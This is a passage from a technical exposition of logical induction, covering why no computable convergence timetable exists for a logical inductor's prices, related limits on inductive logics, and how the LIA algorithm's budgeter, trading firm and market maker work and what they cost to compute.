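The rough reading can be unreliable when a high later price is very unlikely. The theorem allows an error that shrinks to 0 at an unspecified rate. If the chance of a high later price is one in a million, an error of the same size is enough to make the conditional probability meaningless.

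H_n must change gradually because of sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". The later price of this sentence will be extremely close to 50 cents, so a small difference decides whether the sentence is true. If we know that the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and its probability should be close to 0, but if we know only that the price is very close to 50 cents, a probability of about 50% is reasonable. A gradual H_n treats prices on either side of 50 cents almost alike, so the theorem requires only the probability of about 50%.

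### Expectations about the limit price

These results cover prices on later days, even days as far off as the Ackermann function gives, but not the limit price. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether an inductor for PA can have two further properties. PA would have to prove that the limit price P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1 for every φ, and the difference between the inductor's day-n expectation of P_∞(φ) and its day-n price for φ would have to go to zero as n grows.

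The proof about later days doesn't extend to the limit, because a trader can close its bet on day f(n), when the later price is available, but can never observe the limit.

Garrabrant gives an example where the first property holds and the second fails. The example is LIA with an added instruction to set every price to 0 forever if the list of theorems ever becomes inconsistent. PA is consistent, so this never happens. With the instruction added, PA can prove that the limit prices exist, because they exist by the usual argument if PA is consistent and are all 0 if it isn't.

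The price of a sentence that is true by definition approaches 1. But in worlds where PA is inconsistent, its limit price is 0, so the expected value of its limit price approaches the probability that PA is consistent. If that probability is 0.7, the inductor prices the sentence near 1 while its expected limit price is only 0.7. No trader can profit from the gap, because worlds where PA is inconsistent remain plausible forever.

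Garrabrant suggests studying an inductor that adds a sentence to its list only if the sentence is consistent with those already there. PA could then prove that the process is an inductor for some consistent set of sentences, though not that this set is PA. A commenter tried a similar construction but later marked a key step of the proof as false.

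## Why no computable timetable for convergence exists

No computable timetable can show when to trust the prices of a logical inductor for PA, even in the following weak sense. The timetable is a function T that assigns a single day to each sentence φ. The price of φ on day T(φ) must be above 1/2 if PA proves φ and below 1/2 if PA refutes φ. T may assign any day to an independent sentence, the assigned days may be enormously late, and a price may go wrong again afterward.

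### A sentence about its own appointed day

Take any computable T. The self-reference that produced "my price today is below 50 cents" also produces a sentence δ that PA proves equivalent to

"the price of δ on day T(δ) is 1/2 or less".

T and the prices are computable, so a finite calculation finds the price in question, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation. If the price is 1/2 or less, PA proves δ, so the price should have been above 1/2. If the price is above 1/2, PA refutes δ, so the price should have been below 1/2. T therefore fails on δ in both cases.

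Suppose T(δ) is day one billion. If the price of δ is 30 cents that day, δ is a theorem, and if the price is 80 cents, δ is refutable, so in either case the price is still far from its limit. The price will later converge to the correct limit, but a timetable that gave a later day for δ would be a different function, and it would fail on a different sentence.

The theorems of PA and the sentences PA refutes are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always halts can output "yes" on every theorem and "no" on every refutable sentence, whatever it outputs on independent sentences. For any program R that always halts and outputs "yes" or "no", there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "R outputs no on this sentence". If R outputs "no" on it, the sentence is a theorem, and if R outputs "yes", PA refutes it. A computable timetable T would allow a program to separate the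 two sets. The program would compute T(φ), then compute the price of φ on that day, and output "yes" if the price was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.

This argument requires only that a program can calculate the prices, so it applies to every logical inductor and to much cruder methods, such as pricing each sentence at 0 until a proof is found.

### How late the prices can be

Every computable timetable T fails on infinitely many sentences. Suppose T failed on only finitely many. Each of their prices eventually reaches the right side of 1/2, so a correct day exists for each one. A program that stored those days in a table and used T for every other sentence would be a computable timetable with no failures, which is impossible. Nobody would have to know what the table contained, because the contradiction needs only the program's existence.

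We can also say how fast the delays grow with sentence length. Let S(n) be the first day from which the price of every decidable sentence of at most n characters stays on the right side of 1/2. S(n) exists because there are finitely many such sentences. For any computable function f and each n, let δ_n be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of δ_n on day f(n) is 1/2 or less". The price of δ_n is on the wrong side of 1/2 on day f(n), so S(n) is greater than f(n) whenever δ_n has at most n characters.

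The sentence δ_n has at most n characters for all large n, because writing n in binary takes few digits. If the fixed part of δ_n took 5,000 characters and each binary digit took 10, then δ_n would have about 5,200 characters when n is one million. S therefore eventually exceeds every computable function. For example, every large n has some decidable sentence of at most n characters that is on the wrong side on day Ack(n,n).

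### A timetable for theorems alone

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related result about theorems only. Suppose that whenever Γ proves φ, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). Then f can't be computable, provided Γ can represent computable functions.

If f were computable, a program could decide whether Γ proves any given sentence φ by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs 1 − 1/b or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't a theorem, its limit price is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. For example, if the limit price is 0.97, the search might find no day for b = 10, which requires a price of 0.90 or less, but it will find one for b = 100 because the price eventually stays below 0.99.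 No program can decide provability in such a theory, so f isn't computable.

Non-dogmatism is essential here. Without it, a procedure could price every sentence at 1 until a refutation arrives and at 0 from then on. It would price every theorem at 1 from the first day, so f could be 0 for all theorems. The procedure would still have no computable two-sided timetable, since nobody can compute when the refutations will arrive.

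### Computable only in the limit

The limit prices are limit-computable, which means that a program, in this case the inductor, can produce guesses that converge to the right value for each sentence. But they aren't computable. A program that computed them would take a sentence and a margin and return a number within that margin of the limit price. With a margin of 1/4, it would return at least 3/4 for every theorem and at most 1/4 for every refutable sentence. It would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. There is also no computable rate of convergence that covers all sentences, because a program could compute the limit prices by reading each price on the day given by the rate.

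The limit price of a single decidable sentence is 0 or 1, so some one-line program prints it correctly. The impossibility applies to one program that must handle every sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that the limit prices are not even approximable from below, meaning that no program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to the limit price of every sentence. Such a program would give lower bounds for both φ and "not φ", whose limit prices add up to 1. If those bounds reached 0.62 and 0.37, the limit price of φ would have to lie between 0.62 and 0.63. Running the program longer would make this range as narrow as desired, so the limit prices would be computable, which they are not. The same argument rules out falling upper bounds, because subtracting an upper bound for φ from 1 gives a lower bound for "not φ".

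### Finitely many late cases, but how many?

Logical inductors learn theorems in a timely manner, which may seem to conflict with the lack of a computable timetable. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is an efficient sequence of theorems, the price of φ_n on day n is above 50 cents for all but finitely many n. A timetable that assigns day n to φ_n is therefore correct for that sequence except in finitely many late cases, and a finite table could supply the right days for those.

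Each sequence has its own table, but no program can compute even an upper bound on the number of late cases for every efficient sequence of theorems or of refutable sentences. This holds even if we consider only sequences that repeat one sentence forever.

Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and return a number k. If φ is decidable, k must be at least the number of days on which φ's price is on the wrong side of 1/2 or exactly at 1/2. For independent sentences, k can be anything. Run the market for 2k + 1 days and look at the prices of φ:

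- If φ is a theorem, at most k of the prices are 1/2 or less, so at least k + 1 are above 1/2.
- If PA refutes φ, at most k of the prices are 1/2 or more, so at least k + 1 are below 1/2.

The majority side would therefore show whether φ was a theorem or refutable. If k were 3, for example, the first seven days would be enough. A program that computed k could then be used to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do, so no program can compute k.

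The self-referential sentences don't conflict with timely learning either. With f(n) = n, the price of every δ_n is on the wrong side of 1/2 on day n, or exactly at 1/2, and an efficient program can list these sentences. But infinitely many of them are theorems and infinitely many are refutable. No efficient rule can pick out infinitely many of the theorems, because the inductor would then learn to price each such δ_n near a dollar on day n, and those prices would no longer be on the wrong side.

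### Ruining the 23rd day

These proofs apply even when we know exactly which algorithm sets the prices. If we know only that a market is a logical inductor, we know nothing about its prices on a given day, because it would remain a logical inductor if its prices were changed on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations. Their example sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day, so a trader could get a million shares of "1+1=2" for nothing and make a million dollars, but only on that day.

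The proof is short if each day's list has only finitely many non-zero prices. Suppose we change an inductor's prices on some days up to day N, and an efficient trader exploits the altered market. We can build a second trader for the original market that does nothing through day N, then places the same orders as the first. When those orders depend on prices from the altered days, the second trader uses the altered prices, which its program stores as fixed numbers.

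After day N, both traders make the same trades at the same prices, so their worth can differ only by the result of the first trader's early trades. If those trades involved 1,000 shares in all, the difference is at most $1,000 in any world, however long the market runs. The second trader's possible losses are therefore still bounded and its possible gains still unbounded, so it exploits the original market. That contradicts the assumption that the original market was an inductor.

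Any finite record of prices could therefore be the first prices of a logical inductor. A market could price every sentence at 0 for a trillion days and still meet the criterion, provided its later prices came from a logical inductor.

With a particular algorithm such as LIA, someone could in principle calculate the price on day 23. Once the algorithm is chosen, we can no longer pick particular days and give them bad prices, but we still don't have a computable timetable, because the proof about T applies to every computable market.

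### Putnam's conditions and the Gaifman condition

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find closely related limits without using a market. They start with two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences to analyse reasoning from evidence. Its language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities must be accessible. Putnam wanted an inductive logic that could serve as the design for a "learning machine".

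Mercier and colleagues take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic. They measure accessibility by how complex a definition the probabilities need, and treat computability as the ideal. Probabilities are arithmetically definable if a formula of arithmetic specifies them to any desired precision. This requires much less than computability, because the formula may contain many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", which no program can check in general.

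They first examine a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It adds symbols for observable properties to the language of arithmetic, and the arithmetical symbols always refer to the ordinary whole numbers. The probabilities must meet three conditions:

- **G1:** A sentence that is true under every permitted interpretation has probability 1. This covers every truth of arithmetic.
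- **G2:** If no permitted interpretation makes both φ and ψ true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.
- **G3, the Gaifman condition:** The probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0)", "ψ(0) or ψ(1)", "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ψ(2)" and so on.

For example, suppose the probability that at least one of the first n swans is black rises towards 0.3 as n grows. The Gaifman condition then requires the probability that some swan is black to be 0.3.

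No probabilities that meet these conditions are arithmetically definable. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Under G1, the true arithmetical sentences are exactly those with probability 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities would let us pick them out.

Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and required a definition only for the probabilities of simple combinations of observation sentences, since these fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the rich language's expressive power goes unused. Covering only part of arithmetic also helps little because, as they note, computable probabilities would then be available only for sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, such as "PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than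 a trillion symbols".

### Why the Gaifman condition forces truth

One might hope to escape Tarski's theorem by asking only that PA's theorems have probability 1, instead of all the truths of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that this doesn't work if the Gaifman condition stays. Every true sentence of arithmetic still gets probability 1 and every false one gets probability 0. The proof works up through sentences with more and more layers of quantifiers:

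1. Take a sentence "there is an x such that ψ(x)", where a computer can check ψ for each x. If the sentence is true, PA proves it by checking a suitable x, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance, so "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ... or ψ(n)" has probability 0 for every n. The Gaifman condition then gives the whole sentence probability 0.
2. The probability of a negation is 1 minus the probability of the original sentence. So sentences of the form "for every x, ...", with instances that a computer can check, also get 1 if true and 0 if false.
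3. Now take "there is an x such that for every y, ...". By step 2, each instance already has the correct probability, 0 or 1. By the Gaifman condition, the whole sentence gets 1 if some instance is true and 0 otherwise. The same two moves then deal with each further layer.

Every sentence of arithmetic must get probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This includes the twin prime conjecture, although nobody knows whether it is true. Sawin and Demski's result rules out computing these probabilities in the limit, and Tarski's theorem also rules out defining them by any formula of arithmetic.

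Mercier and colleagues also show that the Gaifman condition isn't optional in the 1982 framework. If every interpretation has the same countable list of named objects, then "some swan is black" is true exactly when the first swan is black, or the second, or the third, and so on. The Gaifman condition then follows from G1 and G2. Giving it up therefore requires allowing interpretations with objects that the language can't name, such as non-standard numbers.

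### Replacing truth with provability

The weaker framework has only two conditions, which match the requirements of limit coherence. D1 requires every theorem of PA to have probability 1. D2 requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the probability of A plus the probability of B whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true.

Arithmetically definable probabilities can meet these conditions. One example assigns probability 1 to every sentence in a certain completion of PA and 0 to every other sentence. The construction of this completion starts with the theorems of PA and goes through all sentences in order, adding each one unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation.

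A program can't carry out this construction directly, because it can't always determine whether a refutation exists. But it can proceed as if none exists and revise its choices if it finds one. Each choice changes only finitely many times, so the completion is limit-computable.

Evidence can't change probabilities of 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues mix several completions to allow learning. Suppose one completion includes "the first swan is black" and has weight 0.3, while another includes its negation and has weight 0.7. The sentence then has probability 0.3, and conditioning on the sentence moves all the weight to the first completion. Such mixtures are also limit-computable.

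They then prove that nothing simpler is possible: a program can't approximate probabilities that meet D1 and D2 even from below or from above. If it could do so from below, it could build a completion of PA. Suppose it has already chosen φ_1 and "not φ_2". It would raise its lower bounds on the probabilities of

"φ_1 and not φ_2 and φ_3" and "φ_1 and not φ_2 and not φ_3"

until one of them was above 0, and then choose φ_3 or its negation accordingly. The earlier choices have positive probability together, so at least one of the two must as well, and the wait always ends. Any combination that PA refutes has probability 0, so the choices stay consistent with PA. The program would thus compute a completion that contained every theorem and no refutable sentence, and looking up sentences in it would separate the two.

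### Which conditions the limit prices meet

Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical inductors, but their conditions apply directly to the limit prices of an inductor for PA:

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G1, probability 1 for every truth of arithmetic | No | "PA is consistent" stays below 1 |
| G2, addition for sentences never true together | No | "PA is inconsistent" and "1+1=2" have prices that add up to more than 1 |
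| G3, the Gaifman condition | No | "PA is inconsistent" stays above 0, but every bounded version goes to 0 |
| D1, probability 1 for every theorem | Yes | Limit coherence |
| D2, addition for provably exclusive sentences | Yes | Limit coherence |
| Arithmetically definable | Yes | The inductor computes them in the limit |
| Computable | No | They would separate theorems from refutable sentences |

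The limit prices are therefore about as accessible as D1 and D2 allow. They are also non-dogmatic, which these two conditions don't require. Non-dogmatism rules out probabilities based on a single completion, because those give every independent sentence 0 or 1.

Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define computable probabilities that learn logical facts. One approach they suggest allows inconsistent worlds and requires certainty of B only from someone who has learned both A and "A implies B". The plausible worlds of a logical inductor are similar. Once A and "A implies B" are in D_n, B is true in every plausible world. The day-n prices are computable, but the price of B might not be close to 1 that day.

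### Are long-run guarantees empty?

Scientists constantly rely on statistical methods whose justification concerns very large samples, because they also know from the theory how fast the error shrinks. Quadrupling the number of independent measurements, for instance, typically halves the error in their average. Mercier and colleagues therefore think it is too quick to dismiss long-run guarantees, as people often do, with Keynes's remark that "in the long run, we are all dead". But they conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", because limit-computable probabilities come with no rate of convergence, and a user can't even tell whether the current guess is too high or too low.

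This objection applies to an inductor's limit prices. One possible reply is that the criterion describes an ideal. Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and say that its properties hold only in the limit or with poor convergence bounds. But they designed logical inductors to have only two of the twelve properties on their list, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed.

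The existence proof shows that a computable process can have all twelve properties. This is useful to know even without a convergence rate, because appealing requirements can be incompatible. The Gaifman condition, for example, looks reasonable but rules out every computable approximation for arithmetic.

The logical induction criterion is much less useful for judging a finite reasoner because, unlike a classical Dutch book, it can't show that a finite record of probabilities is irrational. Even if a person gave "1+1=2" a probability of 0 every day of their life, their record could still match the early prices of a logical inductor. The criterion can be used to judge an algorithm, because an algorithm fixes the prices on all future days.

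Garrabrant and colleagues also draw a parallel with the universal semimeasure, another ideal. It has a comparable weakness, because its early predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. But once that choice is fixed, its guarantee covers every finite stretch of data. If a computable predictor has a weight of 2^(−100) in the semimeasure's average, the semimeasure gives the actual observations at least 2^(−100) times the probability that this predictor gives them, whether there are ten observations or ten billion. Over a million observations, that factor amounts to a reduction of less than 0.01% per observation on average.

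Even when every detail of an inductor is fixed, there is no limit comparable to the semimeasure's on how long its prices stay wrong. The semimeasure avoids this problem because it is uncomputable, so its predictions don't depend on when a calculation finishes. The parallel supports studying an unattainable ideal, but it doesn't resolve the objection about convergence rates.

Guarantees specific to one algorithm, LIA, give a better answer. LIA limits the profit of every trader on its list, which limits how many times a price can swing between two fixed levels. Changing the prices on day 23 doesn't undermine this guarantee, because the resulting algorithm is no longer LIA. We can compute the limit on swings if we know the list position of the trader that would profit from them and know in advance the most that trader can lose.

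A limit on swings doesn't determine when a price will converge, because a price can stay wrong for an immense number of days without swinging. No one can use LIA's limit on profits to compute, for every decidable sentence, a limit on the number of days its price is wrong, because the majority test would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

The impossibility proof does not rule out computable timetables that cover fewer sentences. If we can decide every sentence in some class, such as the claims about the digits of π, we can compute T for that class by deciding each φ and then running the market until its price is on the right side of 1/2. This timetable is no use to anyone waiting for the price, because computing T requires deciding φ first. A useful timetable would have to predict the day with less computation than that, from an analysis of how the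 algorithm sets its prices.

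## The known algorithm and what it costs to run

LIA sets each day's prices by simulating a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues build it from three subroutines. A budgeter limits how much each trader can lose, a trading firm combines the limited traders into one large trader, and a market maker chooses prices at which that large trader can make almost no profit.

None of these parts contains any knowledge of mathematics. The deductive process gives LIA only facts such as "sentence 8,517 is false" and "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". LIA's prices become accurate because traders who bet against such facts run out of money.

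### Listing every efficient trader

LIA needs a computable list that includes every efficient trader. No program can recognise in general which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial. On day n, LIA runs each pair's program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day.

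The time limit makes every trader on the list efficient. Every efficient trader also appears somewhere on the list, because some polynomial allows its program enough time. For example, a program that takes 5n² steps never trades when paired with the polynomial n, but trades normally when paired with 6n².

### Limiting losses

Let b be a trader's budget, a whole number of dollars. On day n the budgeter does one of two things:

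- If the trader's orders have already brought its worth to −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time, the budgeter cancels the new order.
- Otherwise, it shrinks the new order as far as necessary to keep the trader's worth at −b or higher in every world plausible on day n.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and only two worlds are plausible:

| World | Worth so far | Left to lose | Possible loss on new order | Fraction allowed |
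|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$7 | $3 | $6 | 1/2 |
| B | +$5 | $15 | $12 | 1 |

The budgeter takes the smaller fraction and halves the order. The possible losses depend on the day's prices, which LIA hasn't set yet, so the fraction is a formula that varies continuously with those prices, as the rules for traders require.

The budgeter doesn't affect a trader whose worth always stays above −b. A trader that exploits the market has a lower bound on its worth, so some budget is large enough to leave all its orders unchanged.

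Once a trader's lowest plausible worth has reached −b, the algorithm cancels all its later orders, even if a proof would have reversed its losses. The trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day until the proof arrives on day 100 has a lowest plausible worth of −$49.50, on day 99. With a budget of $49 it has to stop before the proof arrives, while with a budget of $50 it goes on to make unlimited profits.

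### Adding the traders together

The trading firm includes a copy of every trader with every budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so the firm places that fraction of the copy's order:

| | Budget $1 | Budget $2 | Budget $3 | All budgets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

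A computer can add up the orders of these infinitely many copies. Trader k places no orders before day k, so only the first n traders can have placed orders by day n. Each of them has placed finitely many, so LIA can calculate an upper limit on the trader's losses so far. All copies of that trader with budgets above the limit place the same orders, and the firm can combine them into one.

Each copy can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars of the firm's money. These amounts add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than $2.

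If some efficient trader exploits the market, the firm exploits it too. Say the trader is kth in the list and a budget of b leaves its orders unchanged. The firm omits the trader's orders before day k, but this changes the trader's worth by only a limited amount, so its possible gains are still unlimited. The firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains, and the other budgeted copies of traders can lose it at most $2 in total. Without budgets this argument would fail, because one trader's growing losses could cancel another's growing profits.

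### Finding prices that leave nothing to gain

On day n, the firm's strategy is a formula that turns any set of prices into an order. The market maker has to find prices at which this order can't make money in any world.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that such prices exist by using a rule for adjusting prices. The rule raises a sentence's price by x dollars if the firm would buy x shares of it, and lowers the price by x dollars if the firm would sell x shares, but never moves a price above $1 or below $0. With m sentences, a set of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule is a continuous function from the cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

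At that fixed point, any sentence the firm still wants to buy must cost $1, since otherwise the rule would raise its price, and a share bought for $1 can't make a profit. Any sentence the firm still wants to sell must cost nothing, so selling it can't make a profit either. The firm's order therefore can't make a profit in any world.

Prices in LIA must be rational numbers, but the fixed point may be irrational. For example, if the firm's order were 1/2 − P² shares at price P, the fixed point would be 1/√2. The market maker therefore accepts any prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The order varies continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point always meet this condition. The market maker tries all possible sets of rational prices one at a time until it finds one that meets it.

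The firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar over all days, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too. Therefore no efficient trader exploits LIA's prices, and LIA satisfies the logical induction criterion.

The firm's formula for day n depends on the prices up to day n − 1 and contains the day n prices as unknowns. The market maker then solves for those unknowns, so the calculation is not circular.

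### One sentence and two traders

Suppose LIA's list contained only two traders, and both traded a single sentence φ that the deductive process had listed on day 1. At price P, trader 1 orders 0.8 − P shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader 2 orders 0.2 − P shares. From day 2, with all budgets still in play, the firm's order is

(1/2) × (0.8 − P) + (1/4) × (0.2 − P) = 0.45 − 0.75 × P.

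The weighted trades sum to zero at 60 cents. At that price, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4, and weighting reduces each trade to 0.1 shares.

Since φ is true in every plausible world, trader 2 loses 40 cents on each share it sells, or 16 cents a day. By the end of day 7 it has lost 96 cents. The copy with a $1 budget spends its last 4 cents on day 8 and then stops. Trader 2's total weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8, which raises the price. If the market maker always found the exact fixed point, the prices would be:

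| Days | Trader 2's remaining budgets | Trader 2's weight | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | $1 and up | 1/4 | 60 cents |
| 9–13 | $2 and up | 1/8 | 68 cents |
| 15–20 | $3 and up | 1/16 | 73.3 cents |
| 22–28 | $4 and up | 1/32 | 76.5 cents |

On the days between these periods, one copy of trader 2 is spending the last of its budget, and the price is between its values in the periods before and after.

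With only these two traders, the price would approach 80 cents and go no higher. LIA's full list also includes traders that buy φ at any price. If one of them were trader 3 and bought one share a day, the price would reach a dollar once trader 2 had used up its three smallest budgets.

The proof of φ affects the prices here only through the budgeter. The market maker's condition covers every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including those the deductive process has ruled out. If φ were still undecided, trader 1 would also be using up its budgets, because its shares would be worthless in worlds where φ is false.

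### A cap on each trader's profit

The earlier cap on the profits of a trader that never risks a full dollar extends to any budget. Take trader k, count its trades from day k on, and suppose that its worth never falls to −b in a plausible world. If its worth in some plausible world reaches G dollars, the firm's worth in that world is at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2. The firm's worth is always less than 1, so

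G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

This bound is a deduction from two lemmas in the 2016 paper, not a published theorem. It could be tightened a little, because all copies of trader k with budgets above b place the same orders as the copy with budget b, and including their weights halves the cap.

| Place k | Budget b | Cap on gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $12 |
| 10 | $1 | $6,144 |
| 20 | $1 | $6.3 million |
| 20 | $50 | $3.5 × 10^21 |

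LIA gives very little influence to a trader who has to risk a lot while waiting for proofs, as the last row shows. If "1+1=2" were not proved until day one million, the trader who buys it every day would need a budget of about $500,000, and that trader's cap would have more than 150,000 digits.

If each error gives the trader some minimum profit, a cap on profit also limits the number of errors. Suppose a trader in place 20 watches an efficient sequence of theorems. Whenever it has no money tied up, it buys one share of the day's theorem if the price is 90 cents or less. It gains at least 10 cents per share, so the cap limits it to fewer than 63 million shares.

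A trader that reinvests gives a much better bound. Suppose it starts with $1 and each time buys half as many shares as it has dollars, still waiting for each proof before it buys again. Each purchase increases its money by at least 5%. After 321 purchases it would have at least $6.33 million, which is over the cap, so it can make at most 320. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose the traders in their proof sketches for simplicity and that cleverer ones could exploit a market faster.

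These 320 purchases may be spread over an enormous period. If the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2^n, a trader that buys on day 10 waits until day 1,024, and its next purchase, on day 1,024, ties up its money until day 2^1,024. The cap doesn't include the theorems that LIA underprices while the trader is waiting.

For the universal semimeasure, a comparable limit applies to the sum of all errors. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) cites the standard result for a sequence of bits that some program computes. The error on each bit is 1 minus the probability that the semimeasure gave to the correct value. If the shortest program that computes the sequence has L bits, the errors add up to at most L × ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 plus the constant for a 100-bit program.

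The reinvesting trader's cap has a similar form, growing by about 14 purchases with each place on the list. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program may come after about 10^30 others. The cap would then be more than 10^31 purchases, and the trader could not start until about day 10^30. Weights based on program length would lower the cap, and the proof would still work because it requires only positive weights and a finite limit on the firm's losses.

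### Calm stretches

LIA's cap on price swings does allow one kind of computable deadline. In the earlier example, a trader in place 20 that buys below 30 cents and sells above 50 can complete fewer than 63 million round trips. If we divide the days after day 20 into blocks of a million, at least one of the first 63 million blocks must contain no completed round trip. So by about day 6.3 × 10^13, the price must have gone a million days without rising from below 30 cents to above 50.

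This argument works for calm stretches of any length, but it doesn't identify which stretch is calm or show that the price there is near its limit. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) describes the same situation for martingales, which model a gambler's money in a fair game. Martingales generally have no computable rate of convergence without further assumptions. They do have computable "metastable" rates, which give deadlines for calm stretches and depend only on a bound on the expected size of the process.

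### Where the computing time goes

LIA has to run the traders' programs. Each program runs in polynomial time, but the exponents in their time limits grow without bound along the list, so no single polynomial bounds their combined running time. If trader 60 had a limit of n^60 steps on day n, its program alone could take about 5 × 10^106 steps on day 60.

The budgeter has to check the plausible worlds for each trader. With 60 sentences that can be true or false independently, there are 2^60 combinations, or about 1.2 × 10^18. Deciding whether any combination satisfies a list of Boolean statements is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In the 2016 paper's construction, the budgeter also writes the result into the trader's strategy as a formula with a term for each relevant world, which the market maker then has to evaluate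 repeatedly.

The market maker can check a set of prices much faster than it does in the paper, where it goes through every assignment of true and false to the sentences. The prices must meet the market maker's condition under every assignment, so the firm's largest possible gain is the sum of its largest possible gains on each sentence. For 60 sentences, this takes 60 short calculations instead of a check of 2^60 assignments.

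The number of price sets to check is a bigger problem. If the market maker tries every price from 0 to 100 cents in steps of 1 cent, each sentence has 101 possible prices. For 60 sentences there are

101^60 ≈ 1.8 × 10^120

combinations. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Even at one operation per combination, a full search would take almost twice that many.

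Steps of 1 cent also become too coarse as the market maker's tolerance shrinks. If day 60 required steps of about 2^(−60) dollars, there would be roughly 2^3,600 combinations, a number with 1,084 digits.

The market maker can stop at the first acceptable set of prices, so its search could be much shorter than these totals. Garrabrant and colleagues use exhaustive search only to prove that LIA is computable, and their proof would work with any other method that always finds acceptable prices.

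### Faster searches for a fixed point

When only one sentence is traded, the market maker can find its price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. It first tries 50 cents. If the firm would buy at that price, the market maker looks for a higher one, and if the firm would sell, it looks for a lower one. Ten steps narrow the range to about a tenth of a cent, and each further step halves it.

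For more sentences, no such shortcut exists if the search method can only try prices and observe the resulting orders. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) calculates how many trials it takes to find an approximate fixed point in d dimensions. A method that must choose all its trials in advance needs about (1/ε)^d trials, where ε is the permitted error. If it can choose a second batch based on the results of the first, the exponent falls to d²/(d+1), and with more batches it approaches d − 1.

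For 60 sentences and an error of 1%, this reduces the number of trials from about 10^120 to 10^118. These figures leave out constant factors, which may depend on the number of sentences.

The market maker has more information than such a method because it has the formula for the firm's orders, but a formula doesn't make the general problem easy. Finding a fixed point of a function given by a formula belongs to a class of problems called PPAD. In the defining problem of this class, we know one end of a path in an exponentially large network and have to find another end, either of that path or of a different one. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. Most researchers believe there is none, though this is unproven.

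*On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation* (2019) traces how these hardness results became stronger. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding fixed points is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, when the permitted error is exponentially small. Later work extended this to larger errors, and *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard for some constant error that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

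Rounding prices more coarsely doesn't avoid the difficulty either. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that a discrete version of the problem is still PPAD-complete on a grid with only eight values in each direction, if the number of dimensions can grow.

We can turn these fixed-point problems into pricing problems for a trader. Let f be a continuous function that takes a set of prices P and returns another set of prices, all between 0 and 1, and let the trader order f(P) − P shares of each sentence. If it buys x shares of a sentence at price p, then f's value for that sentence is p + x. This is at most 1, so x is at most 1 − p, and the trader's possible gain, x × (1 − p), is at least x². If the market maker keeps the gain below 2^(−n), then x is below 2^(−n/2), so p is within 2^(−n/2) of f's value. The same reasoning works for sales. Acceptable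 prices for this trader therefore give an approximate fixed point of f.

The market maker's task is therefore PPAD-hard in the worst case if it has to handle arbitrary traders. That doesn't show that LIA faces a hard case every day, because its firm is a particular mixture of traders, most of which have tiny weights. An approximate method might work well on that mixture, but there is no proof of this.

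### Running time and convergence rates

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss running time only briefly. They designed LIA to make the theory clear and not to run efficiently, and they don't calculate how long it takes to compute a day's prices. They note that the running time has no single value because it depends heavily on how one lists the traders and the possible prices.

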